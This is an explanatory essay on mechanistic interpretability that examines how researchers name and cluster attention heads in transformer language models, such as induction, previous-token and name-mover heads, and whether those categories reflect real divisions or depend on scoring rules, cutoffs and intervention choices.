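# Hand-made categories and data-driven clusters of neural network components

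## What is being sorted, and what would make a category real?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its builders choose how it learns but not what it learns, so they cannot tell from the design what any part of the finished network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

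Researchers name groups of neural network components, such as induction heads, previous-token heads and name-mover heads. Such a name suggests that the components have more in common than passing the same test. Sometimes they do, but in other cases the group exists because of the prompts, task or cutoff the researcher chose. The same doubt applies to groups that an algorithm computes from measurements.

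### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a shared channel called the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

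Most layers have two parts. One consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. For each token, a head computes how much to read from that token and from each earlier one. These weights make up its attention pattern, a table in which every row sums to 1. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at token i. The head gives each earlier token j the score xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores for token i into the weights Aᵢⱼ. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

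Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The four W matrices are learned in training and act only in pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from there. Two heads can therefore have the same attention pattern but opposite effects on the output, so grouping heads by attention may not match grouping them by effect. A head can also attend to a token that has little effect on its output. Elhage and colleagues note that a head with nothing useful to read often attends to a default token, usually the first, and copies almost nothing from it. Such a token is now called a sink.

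The induction head is the standard example of a named head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head attends to B and raises the predicted probability of B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which stores at B's position the information that the preceding token was A.

The other part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Its units are neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation. Both neurons and heads are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit does several unrelated jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers.

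A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network used to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector from the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a sum of stored directions, one for each nonzero number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero numbers. The stored directions form a dictionary, and each entry is a learned feature.

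The copy is imperfect. *Open Problems* cites an experiment in which researchers put a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Interpretability papers also use the word "feature" for at least four things, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists as neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit.

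### Categories and clusters

A researcher using hand-made categories defines each one in advance by the role its members play, then tests every component for membership. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) sorted the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this way. It counts 16 induction heads, 11 previous-token heads and 3 "Bloom filter" heads, which respond to whether a token has already occurred in the context. The other 114 heads fit none of the three categories.

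To cluster components, a researcher measures them all in the same way, computes how similar they are, and runs an algorithm that groups similar ones. The researcher names the groups afterwards, if at all. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) clustered attention patterns and found groups with square-shaped structures. These fit the description of an existing category, "global patterns", but looked quite different from the published examples of it. The existing taxonomy was too coarse to distinguish the two.

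Clusters still depend on the researcher's choices. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) goes through the decisions that every cluster analysis requires. For attention heads, the researcher must decide whether to include all the heads in a model or only those that matter for some task. They must also decide whether to measure where the heads attend, what they write or what happens when they are removed, and whether to use ordinary prose, computer code or random tokens as input. They must then choose a distance, an algorithm and usually the number of clusters. K-means, one of the most common algorithms, assigns each object to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, largely regardless of whether any gap separates the groups. If the number is set to five, it will return five clusters even from a featureless cloud of points.

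Hennig also warns that a real division may not show up in the chosen data. Men and women may answer an attitude survey the same way, and clustering the answers would then not recover the two groups. He distinguishes "realist" clustering, which aims to discover an existing structure, from "constructive" clustering, which divides the data for some practical purpose. Researchers cannot tell from an algorithm's output which of the two they have achieved.

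A hand-made category need not be arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests why the induction head has been such a successful category. Its definition refers to sequences of tokens, the units on which the model operates, rather than to a human concept. Keeping track of earlier sequences is also an obvious way to improve next-token prediction, which is what training rewards.

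### Natural kinds

Philosophers have long argued about what makes a classification more than a convenience. They call a category a natural kind if it corresponds to a real grouping in the world. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives "water", "dog" and "hurricane" as examples. It explains that, on the realist view, such categories are useful because they track actual similarities, so what people learn from some members holds for others.

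On the strictest account, a kind has an essence, a property that all its members and nothing else have. Chemical elements have one, their atomic number. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser condition for cases such as biological species, which have no essence. For him, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism, which he called homeostatic, keeps them together. No member needs every property and the kind's boundaries may blur, but it still supports prediction because the properties do not occur together by chance. For induction heads, the cluster might include a characteristic attention pattern, an OV circuit that copies, and a drop in the model's performance on repeated text when someone disables the head. The link to a previous-token head could be part of the mechanism that keeps these properties together.

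Boyd's account includes a rule for correcting a classification. A kind should be split if two mechanisms turn out to underlie it, and two kinds should be merged if they share one mechanism. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argues that applying this rule always requires some convention. People have to decide where one mechanism stops and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. Both decisions unavoidably depend in part on what they want to explain.

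Induction heads show the difficulty. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small specialise in matching a long preceding string and others in matching a short one. All of them continue a repeated sequence, so under a coarse description they share one mechanism. But a researcher who wonders why the model has so many apparently redundant induction heads needs the finer description, which distinguishes two mechanisms.

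Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use similar reasoning against the idea of "One True Decomposition" of a network. Their example is feature splitting, in which SAEs return fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones depending on the experimenter's settings. No principle determines which set is correct. Many researchers treat this as a defect of the method, but Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no uniquely correct set, just as biology has no single correct level between the molecule and the ecosystem. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

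Some groupings are still better than others. The researcher chooses the question and the level of detail, but she does not then control whether the heads fall into separate groups at that level. A grouping therefore gains support by passing a test it could have failed. Hennig (2015) takes a similar position in *What are the true clusters?*. He holds that data alone cannot reveal the true clusters, but he also adopts the philosopher Hasok Chang's description of reality as whatever is not subject to one's will.

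### Five tests of a real division

Interpretability researchers usually support a claim about a component's role by reading information out of it, removing it and restoring it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) notes that the field has no agreed protocol for validating such claims. Five tests can show how far a group of components depends on the choices that produced it.

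1. A gap between groups. Few components should lie near the border, so that a small change in the cutoff leaves membership alone. The 16 induction heads of GPT-2 small, for example, should score well above all the others. It is not enough that the three categories in *The Anxiety of Influence* have no head in common, because strict cutoffs on three smooth scales could produce the same result.

2. Agreement between independent kinds of measurement. Elhage and colleagues picked out the induction heads of a two-layer model by how strongly they read from an earlier head. They then measured something else, namely how far each head's QK circuit matches identical tokens and its OV circuit copies them. All the induction heads landed in the same extreme corner of the plot. The authors considered whether this was circular and answered that a strong connection to an earlier head does not have to be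 a matching one.

3. Survival on new inputs. The same heads behaved as predicted on strings of random tokens repeated three times, which resemble nothing in the training text.

4. Recurrence in a refit, which is the same model trained again from a different random start. Quirke trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction three times, and a compact internal state that could override the requested operation formed in only one of the three runs.

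5. Correct prediction of what an intervention does. Quirke found a head in the model Qwen2.5-7B that looked like part of the machinery for adding clock times. If it carried the instruction to add, then moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should have pushed the model towards the sum. The log-probability of that answer did rise, by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head had carried over general context and not the operation.

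These tests can give conflicting results. Quirke's head had passed several easier checks. Disabling it and four others damaged time arithmetic far more than other tasks, and restoring its activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage done by its removal. Recurrence can also be partial. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) clustered the twenty heads that best matched human brain data in one model, then looked for the same attention profiles in 17 others. Two profiles recurred, one centred on repetition and one on novelty, but the number and make-up of the clusters changed.

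Only the gap bears directly on whether a group is discrete. Human height would pass the other four tests easily. A tape measure and a laser agree about it, it stays the same in a new room, every generation has tall people, and it predicts who will hit their head on a low beam. None of that makes tall people a type. (Finding a gap in noisy data with many dimensions takes statistical tests of its own.)

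### Type, continuum or mixture

A label such as "induction head" can therefore describe at least three different situations. The heads given that label may form a discrete type, with a distinct profile and few intermediate cases. They may occupy one region of a continuum, as tall people do. Or the label may name one of several jobs that a mixed component does.

Copying looks like a continuum. Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, but acknowledged that the boundary could be drawn in many slightly different ways. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that pass on a blend of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This is copying in a sense, though no single token is copied. The repetition and novelty profiles may also form a continuum. The more a head resembled one profile, the less it tended to resemble the other (a correlation of −0.83),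 as one would expect if the two were ends of a single scale.

Some heads may mix several functions. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery* shows patterns that combine high attention near the diagonal with vertical stripes, and it takes them as a hint that some heads do more than one thing. An average score cannot distinguish a mixture from a continuum. Suppose a head scores 0.5 on an induction test that runs from 0 to 1. It may put half its attention on the right token every time, or it may put all its attention there on half of the texts and do something unrelated on the rest. In the first case, a number on a scale describes the head accurately. In the second, the induction label is correct for some inputs and wrong for others, and it might fit a unit smaller than the head better.

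A label can be useful without marking a discrete type. Gene-expression data, for example, often show continuous variation where biologists had expected separate cell types. Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, describes a "gray zone" in which experts disagree about whether they are looking at one species or two, and suggests that cell types may have one as well. He also reports a proposal to treat cell types as fuzzy sets, in which a cell belongs to several types with different probabilities. He quotes the biologist Allon Klein, who called the concept of cell type "poorly defined and incredibly useful." Hennig makes the same point about social classes, which help people describe inequality even in societies with no clear lines between classes. A researcher can likewise use the label "induction head" to predict what a head will probably do with a repeated string, whether or not the model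 contains a separate class of such heads.

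## How does an attention head get its name?

Researchers name attention heads in two main ways. They score how closely a head's attention pattern fits a template, such as "attends to the previous token", or they interfere with the head and name it after the effect on the model's output. The two methods can give different results for the same head. With either method, researchers must choose which inputs to use, how to average and where to set cutoffs, and different choices have produced different lists of heads for the same model.

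### Scores from attention patterns

A pattern score adds up selected cells of the attention pattern and averages the result over many rows. Write A(i, j) for the weight that the token at position i gives to the token at position j, and let position 1 hold BOS, the marker that opens a text. For a text of n tokens, three simple scores are:

- Previous-token score: the mean of A(i, i−1) over i = 2, …, n.
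- Sink score: the mean of A(i, 1) over i = 2, …, n.
- Local score with window w: the mean of A(i, i) + A(i, i−1) + … + A(i, i−w) over i = w+2, …, n. Starting at w+2 keeps BOS outside the window.

An induction score needs a text with a known repetition. If a sequence of p tokens occurs twice in a row, each token in the second copy has a twin p positions back. The token that followed the twin is p−1 positions back, and an induction head should attend to it. This gives two more scores:

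- Induction score: the mean of A(i, i−p+1) over the second copy.
- Duplicate-token score: the mean of A(i, i−p) over the second copy.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied these two scores and the previous-token score to GPT-2 small, using 100 random tokens repeated once.

All five scores run from 0 to 1, but the categories they define can overlap. A perfect previous-token head is also a perfect local head for any window of one or more tokens. The researcher chooses both the window size and the score at which a head gets the label.

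### The repeated-random-token test

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the team's earlier work defined "induction head" vaguely, as a name for heads with a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Larger models were much harder to analyse directly from their weights, so the paper defines the term by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token when it last appeared (prefix matching), and raises that token's logit, its score as a possible next token (copying).

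To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common. They repeated the sequence four times, put a start marker in front, and averaged the attention weights from each token to its correct targets in earlier copies. To measure copying, they ran the model on 25 random tokens and converted the head's output into changes in logits. They subtracted the mean change and set negative values to zero. The copying score is the attended token's share of what remains, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

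In ordinary prose, a head may attend to a word because that word would fit well in the next position, even if no sequence has repeated. The random tokens rule out this explanation, because in a random sequence only the earlier repetition makes one continuation more likely than another.

Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that match prefixes on real text get unusually low scores if the test leaves out a detail as small as the start marker. They also found that heads show the two properties imperfectly and that the measurements form a continuum, though a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. The distribution was sharper in their small models than in their large ones.

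Later researchers have changed the test for induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses 50 random tokens repeated four times and drops the copying requirement, arguing that high prefix-matching scores are enough to identify induction heads. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) keeps both requirements but measures copying from the weights, using the eigenvalues λ of the head's OV circuit. These show whether attending to a token raises or lowers that token's own logit. The score is Σλ / Σ|λ|, which equals 1 when every eigenvalue is positive. A head that passes only the prefix-matching test has an induction-like QK circuit but could write something other than the token it attends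 to.

### One row of attention, three labels

A single row of an attention pattern can support several labels. For example, in the token sequence BOS A B C A, the last A might give 0.55 of its attention to BOS, 0.05 to the first A, 0.25 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to itself. The induction target is B, because B followed the first A.

| Template | Tokens counted | Raw weight | Share with BOS excluded |
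|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | BOS | 0.55 | – |
| Induction | B | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Local, w = 2 | B, C, last A | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Previous token | C | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Duplicate token | first A | 0.05 | 0.11 |

BOS receives the most weight, so this looks like a sink head. But BOS may be only a default target, so a researcher may exclude it and look at how the head divides the remaining 0.45. B's share of that is 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56, which suggests an induction head. The last three tokens together receive 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, which suggests a local head.

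The higher score alone is not enough to name the head, because the local template covers three of the four remaining tokens and the induction template covers only one. A head that spread its attention evenly over those four tokens would score 0.75 on the local template and 0.25 on the induction template. The row's local score is 1.2 times that baseline, and its induction score is 2.2 times that baseline.

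The two templates overlap here only because the repetition is so short that B is both the induction target and a near neighbour. In Wang and colleagues' test, the induction target lies 99 positions back, so a local head with a small window cannot pass it by accident.

A head's score averages many such rows, and the choice of rows can change the label. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the induction target whenever there is one, and 0.9 on BOS otherwise. In a text where one token in ten has a target, the head's sink score is at least 0.81. Its induction score is 0.9 if the researcher averages only the rows with a target, but 0.09 if she averages all rows and counts those without a target as zero. One catalogue could therefore list the head as a strong induction head and another as a sink head.

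### Names from causal effect: the name movers

Wang and colleagues started from a task, indirect object identification, rather than a template, and searched GPT-2 small for the heads that perform it. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The right name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56 across all 100,000.

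To find the heads that produce this difference, Wang and colleagues developed a technique called path patching. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names in place of the originals. Save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but replace the chosen head's output at the last token with its output from the altered copy. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, so that the change cannot travel through them.
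3. Measure how much the logit difference between the two names changes.

A large drop means that the head was directly supporting the right name. Three heads stood out: L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.)

The researchers then looked at what these heads had in common. On average, the three gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copied names, independently of where they attended. They passed the model's internal vector for a name through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. They called the three "name mover heads".

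Wang and colleagues then worked backwards to find which heads influenced the name movers, and which heads influenced those. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, including duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads. Most of these names combine a causal finding with a description of the attention pattern. For example, the two main induction heads were included in the circuit because they affected later heads. Both then scored among the top five heads in the model on the random-token test.

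One class is named almost entirely for how its heads respond to an intervention. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They named eight of these "backup name mover heads", using an effect of more than 2% as the cutoff, which they describe as arbitrary. Before the intervention, the eight did not share an attention pattern: four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the wrong name, and one attended to the second mention of the wrong name and wrote against it.

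### Where pattern and effect disagree

The name-mover circuit includes L10H7 and L11H10, two heads also found through path patching. They attend to names just as the name movers do, but lower the logits of those names instead of raising them.

A head can also fit a template but have little measurable effect. *The Anxiety of Influence* reports that L3H0 attends to repeated words 51 times as strongly as to a baseline of other words. Removing the head changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by half a percent or less.

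Conversely, a head can get a name without fully showing the attention pattern that the name implies. L5H8 and L5H9 affected the name-mover circuit as Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to. But L5H8 gave less than 0.1 of its attention to the induction target, and L5H9 also attended to several earlier tokens, so they called both "fuzzy" induction heads. They also called L0H10 a fuzzy duplicate-token head, though it did not stand out on random tokens. On web text it mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to the earlier mention.

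*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tests more directly whether the function requires the pattern. It trained models with a penalty on prefix matching, which is attention to the usual induction target. Some of these models still learned to repeat random sequences, using heads that read the information from a position one away from that target. A search for the standard pattern would miss those heads, although the model can still do what induction heads normally enable.

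Labels based on causal effect also have a weakness, because the effect depends on the intervention. A researcher can remove a head by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the head's average output. Wang and colleagues prefer the average because later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. They computed that average over sentences with three unrelated names, since an average over the original task sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice.

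*The Anxiety of Influence* shows how much this choice can matter. Its author used both methods to remove the four heads he had first identified as Bloom filters. When he set their outputs to zero, perplexity rose by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and hardly changed on the others, as expected if the heads specialise in repetition. When he replaced their outputs with averages, it rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on those without. For four induction heads, zeroing the outputs raised perplexity on repeated words by 151.5%, while averaging them raised it by 1.5%.

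A name based on causal tests also reflects the task used in those tests. "Name mover" describes what three heads do in sentences about giving things to people. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of their name-moving heads also affect predictions on repeated random tokens, which contain no such sentences. Later research has reinterpreted the name movers as having a more general function.

### Different rules, different members

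Researchers disagreed over how to label attention heads before the induction head was described. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues (2019) studied a translation model and called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was the token just before or just after. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early Google language model that reads text in both directions. They sorted about 400 pictures of attention patterns by hand into five visual classes, such as vertical stripes, diagonals and blocks, and trained an image classifier to sort the rest.

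These rules cannot be converted into one another, or into an average score. A head that gives the previous token 0.3 of its attention in every row and spreads the rest thinly passes the 90% rule, but fails a cutoff of 0.5 on the previous-token score. A head that gives the previous token 0.99 in four rows out of five, and attends elsewhere in the fifth, has an average of at least 0.79 but fails the 90% rule. Kovaleva's classifier would probably label both patterns as diagonal. It also labels one picture at a time, so the same head can fall into different classes on different texts.

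GPT-2 small is useful for comparing labels because several groups have labelled the same 144 heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, needed labels to test a way of comparing heads by their weights. They adopted Wang and colleagues' labels but rescored the heads on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. For induction and previous-token heads, they took the ten highest scorers and labelled those that did not already have another name.

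| Source | How a head becomes an induction head | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Affects the name-mover circuit and has a suitable attention pattern | 4, including 2 "fuzzy" |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | Is among the top ten by induction score and has no other label | 6 |
| *The Anxiety of Influence* | Passes the repeated-random-token test at an unstated cutoff | 16 |

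Only two of Wang and colleagues' four induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, are on the new list. The other two, L5H8 and L5H9, have a weak ("fuzzy") pattern and were on the original list because of their causal effect. Wang and colleagues listed only the induction heads that matter for one task, so the additional heads on the new list do not contradict theirs. But the two missing heads reflect a disagreement about whether a head with a weak pattern and the right effect should be called an induction head.

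The five highest induction scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues published lie between 0.849 and 0.936. The sixth is 0.474, and the scores then decline gradually to 0.367 for the tenth. A cutoff of 0.5 would give five induction heads, and 0.4 would give nine. A cutoff of 0.3, which both *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* use, would give at least ten. A list of 16 would have to include heads that score 0.367 or lower. The top five heads thus look like a distinct group on this score, while whether the sixth to sixteenth are included depends on the selection rule.

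The top-ten rule selects heads from both sides of that gap and excludes heads that already have names. The name movers L9H9 and L9H6 have induction scores of 0.458 and 0.437. L5H0 has a lower score, 0.425, but is the only one of the three to get the induction label, because the other two already had names. The rule gives each head one label even when its scores would support several.

Previous-token heads have a different distribution, in which only one head scores far above the rest. L4H11 scores 0.988, the next head 0.533 and the tenth 0.330. Yet Yamagiwa and colleagues list ten previous-token heads and *The Anxiety of Influence* lists 11, although there is no gap in the scores near either cutoff.

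Even a clear gap between scores can mislead, as the head L3H0 shows. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank it second of 144 heads on the duplicate-token score, at 0.660. *The Anxiety of Influence* ranks it 50th, although that paper also reports following Wang and colleagues' procedure. L3H0 had earlier passed the paper's test for Bloom filter heads with a selectivity of 51, while the best head below the gap reached only 2.7. The paper then fixed the length of the text and varied only the number of different words. L3H0 responded to every new word as if it had occurred before, even when the context held only five different words. The paper concluded that L3H0 attends broadly to all earlier text, and removed it from the category. The selectivity score had not separated memory for particular words from attention to earlier text in general.

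### A catalogue of head types

By 2024 researchers had named dozens of types of attention head. Zheng and colleagues (2024) surveyed them in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, using four stages that they compare to human problem-solving. Heads in the knowledge recalling stage retrieve information that the model learned in training. Heads in the in-context identification stage, including previous-token heads, pick out structure and relevant content in the prompt. Heads in the latent reasoning stage, where the survey places induction heads, combine this information. Heads in the expression preparation stage help turn the result into an output.

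The survey sorts discovery methods separately. Some researchers change or replace a head's output and observe the effect. Others compute a score or train an additional model, such as a classifier that reads information from the head's activations.

This arrangement is useful for finding earlier work on a given function. Its entries come from different models, tasks and tests, so it isn't a full list of the heads in any one model. Two entries may describe the same head under different conditions, and one entry may cover heads that some researchers would separate. The four stages are also the survey's own framework, and a head can fit more than one. An induction head, for example, could equally well belong to in-context identification, since it has to find an earlier match before it can copy anything.

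### The case for simple scores

Pattern scores remain popular partly because they are easy to compute. A researcher needs only random tokens and a few runs of the model, with no labelled data or prompts written for a task. Olsson and colleagues computed their scores throughout training for all their models. They removed heads one at a time only in the small models, because this took by far the most compute of all their measurements.

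The test also transfers easily to other kinds of data. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, which processes both speech and text, using random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens, or the two interleaved. Similar heads matched prefixes in all three cases, though their scores varied. A label based on sentences about Mary and John would have been much harder to apply to speech.

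Two groups can get similar scores for the same attention heads and still label them differently. Yamagiwa and colleagues found broadly the same pattern of scores across GPT-2 small as Wang and colleagues had, although they drew their random tokens from a smaller part of the vocabulary. Their lists of induction heads differ mainly because each group used a different rule to assign labels from the scores. Readers can apply another cutoff if a paper publishes its scores and inputs, but not if it only lists the induction heads.

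The strongest argument for the induction score is that it is linked to a mechanism researchers can check in other ways. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, Olsson and colleagues found that their prefix-matching score agreed well with a measure computed from the weights. That measure shows how strongly a head's QK circuit responds to matching tokens in the output of previous-token heads in earlier layers. Their copying score likewise agreed with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit.

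Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the labels more directly in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models, he replaced each head's attention with the ideal pattern its name implies and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern avoided 99% of the damage, so the name almost completely describes where that head needs to attend. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

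## Does one head do one job?

Catalogues of attention heads usually give each head one name, although its scores may support several names and it may behave differently in a novel than in computer code. Researchers who have checked every head in a model against several categories have found few that fit exactly one. It is harder to tell whether the rest do several jobs, because overlapping definitions or an incomplete description of a single job can produce the same result.

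### Overlapping roles in BERT

*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to count heads with more than one role. The researchers studied the 144 heads of BERT after further training on each of four language tasks. Earlier work had used a different kind of score for each role and relied on averages that a few unusual sentences could inflate. Pande and colleagues replaced these with one ratio. For each token, they listed the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, and called this list the attention sieve. The sieve of a local head holds the tokens within about two positions, and that of a syntactic head holds the tokens that a grammar parser links to the current one. The sieve of a block head holds the tokens in the same sentence, and that of a delimiter head holds the special markers that open a text and separate its sentences.

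If the text has n tokens and the sieve holds s of them, the ratio is:

sieve bias = (attention on the sieve / s) ÷ (1 / n)

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role. Pande and colleagues gave a head a role if its mean score for that role over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3 in a one-sided test at the 5% level. They chose 3 because it was the first whole number above the overall average of about 2.8. They tested each role separately, so a head could have several.

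On average over the four tasks, 73% of heads were delimiter heads and only 9% had no role. Depending on the task, 42% to 89% of syntactic heads were also local heads. When the researchers divided the four roles into nine finer ones, they found a head that performed eight of them.

Much of this overlap comes from how language is structured. Pande and colleagues point out that grammatically related words tend to be near each other. A head that attends to nearby tokens will therefore also attend to grammatically related ones. Testing heads on sentences that put related words far apart would show whether a head attends based on position or grammar.

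The ratio also makes it easy for one head to earn several labels. In a text of 50 tokens with two delimiters, a head reaches a delimiter score of 3 with 12% of its attention (3 × 2 / 50). With a sieve of five tokens, it reaches a local score of 3 with 30%. A head could therefore earn both labels and still have more than half its attention left for other roles. The significance test does not make the labels any more discrete. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, which Pande and colleagues took as a sign of clear decisions, but with 1,000 inputs, a head whose average score is only slightly above 3 can still get a very small p-value.

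### A census of Mistral-7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured how each of the 1,024 heads in the open model Mistral-7B divides its attention, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin sorted the attention into twelve operations according to where the attended token was. Five are distance bands: the token itself, the previous token, and tokens 2–8, 9–16 and 17–64 positions back. The others include induction targets, earlier copies of the current token, matching quotation marks, sentence starts, and content words at least 65 positions back. Oskin left out sinks, which took 60% of all attention, and calculated shares of the rest.

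| Grouping | Result for the 1,024 heads |
|---|---|
| Twelve operations | 1 near-pure, 18 mixed, 1,005 diffuse |
| The same, plus distant function words (such as articles and commas) | 1 near-pure, 91 mixed, 932 diffuse |
| Four broad families | 191 near-pure local, 159 mixing two families, 674 mixing local reading with distant content and function words |

For the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention. Naming each head after its largest operation would therefore leave out most of what a typical head attends to. Those names would cover 490 heads that read distant content, 214 previous-token heads, 208 heads that read 17–64 tokens back, and 112 others.

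A head classed as "diffuse" may still do only one job. Suppose a head's attention fades gradually with distance, so that each of the five distance bands gets 20%. The head is diffuse under the twelve operations but perfectly local once the bands are merged. Oskin notes that heads do spread their attention smoothly over distance and look near-pure only after the local operations are combined. The twelve operations are hand-made categories, so the census shows how poorly heads fit this particular set. A head that always attended to the subject of the sentence would also spread its attention across several bands, because subjects occur at many distances.

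Some heads are also more specialised than the pooled figures suggest. Induction targets, the tokens that follow an earlier match with the current text, received only 3.4% of non-sink attention overall, but L18H0 gave them about half of its attention. Oskin also compared the attention a token received with the head's average for tokens at the same distance. By this measure, 107 heads gave at least three times the average attention to a token that followed a one-token match, and for 101 of them the preference grew with the length of the match. A tenth of the heads therefore have a marked preference for induction targets, though almost none give them most of their attention. A ratio detects a preference even if it takes up little of a head's attention, which helps explain why Pande and colleagues found so many roles and Oskin found so few pure heads.

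### Attention and output

Neither count shows what the heads contribute to the model's output, since both use attention weights alone. Oskin removed no heads in the census.

Whether a head counts as "inactive" depends heavily on the definition. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve definitions, based on attention weights, the size of the vectors a head reads, or the size of its output. When each definition picked out about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, even the two most similar lists shared only 58% of the heads that appeared on either one.

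Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero while 14 models answered multiple-choice exam questions. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. For most models, the best way to find inactive heads was to compare the size of each head's output with that of others in its layer. Attention to the first token, the usual test for a sink, missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. The researchers selected heads afresh for each input, so a head that was inactive on one text may be active on another.

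### Heads that wait for the right input

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B whose behavior depends on the text. It is a sink head on Wikipedia articles, where removing it makes no difference, but it attends elsewhere on code from GitHub, where removing it considerably harms the model's performance.

Induction heads can switch in the same way. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured attention in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. On ordinary text, induction heads looked like pure sinks, and three in GPT-2 gave 79–97% of their attention to the opening marker. Li then gave the models a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction heads attended to the marker during the first half, but in the second half they put 84–93% of their attention on the induction target.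 Previous-token heads behaved the same on both kinds of text. Li used only 8 to 32 sequences for each condition and measured only attention, not the heads' outputs, but the switch appeared in all three models.

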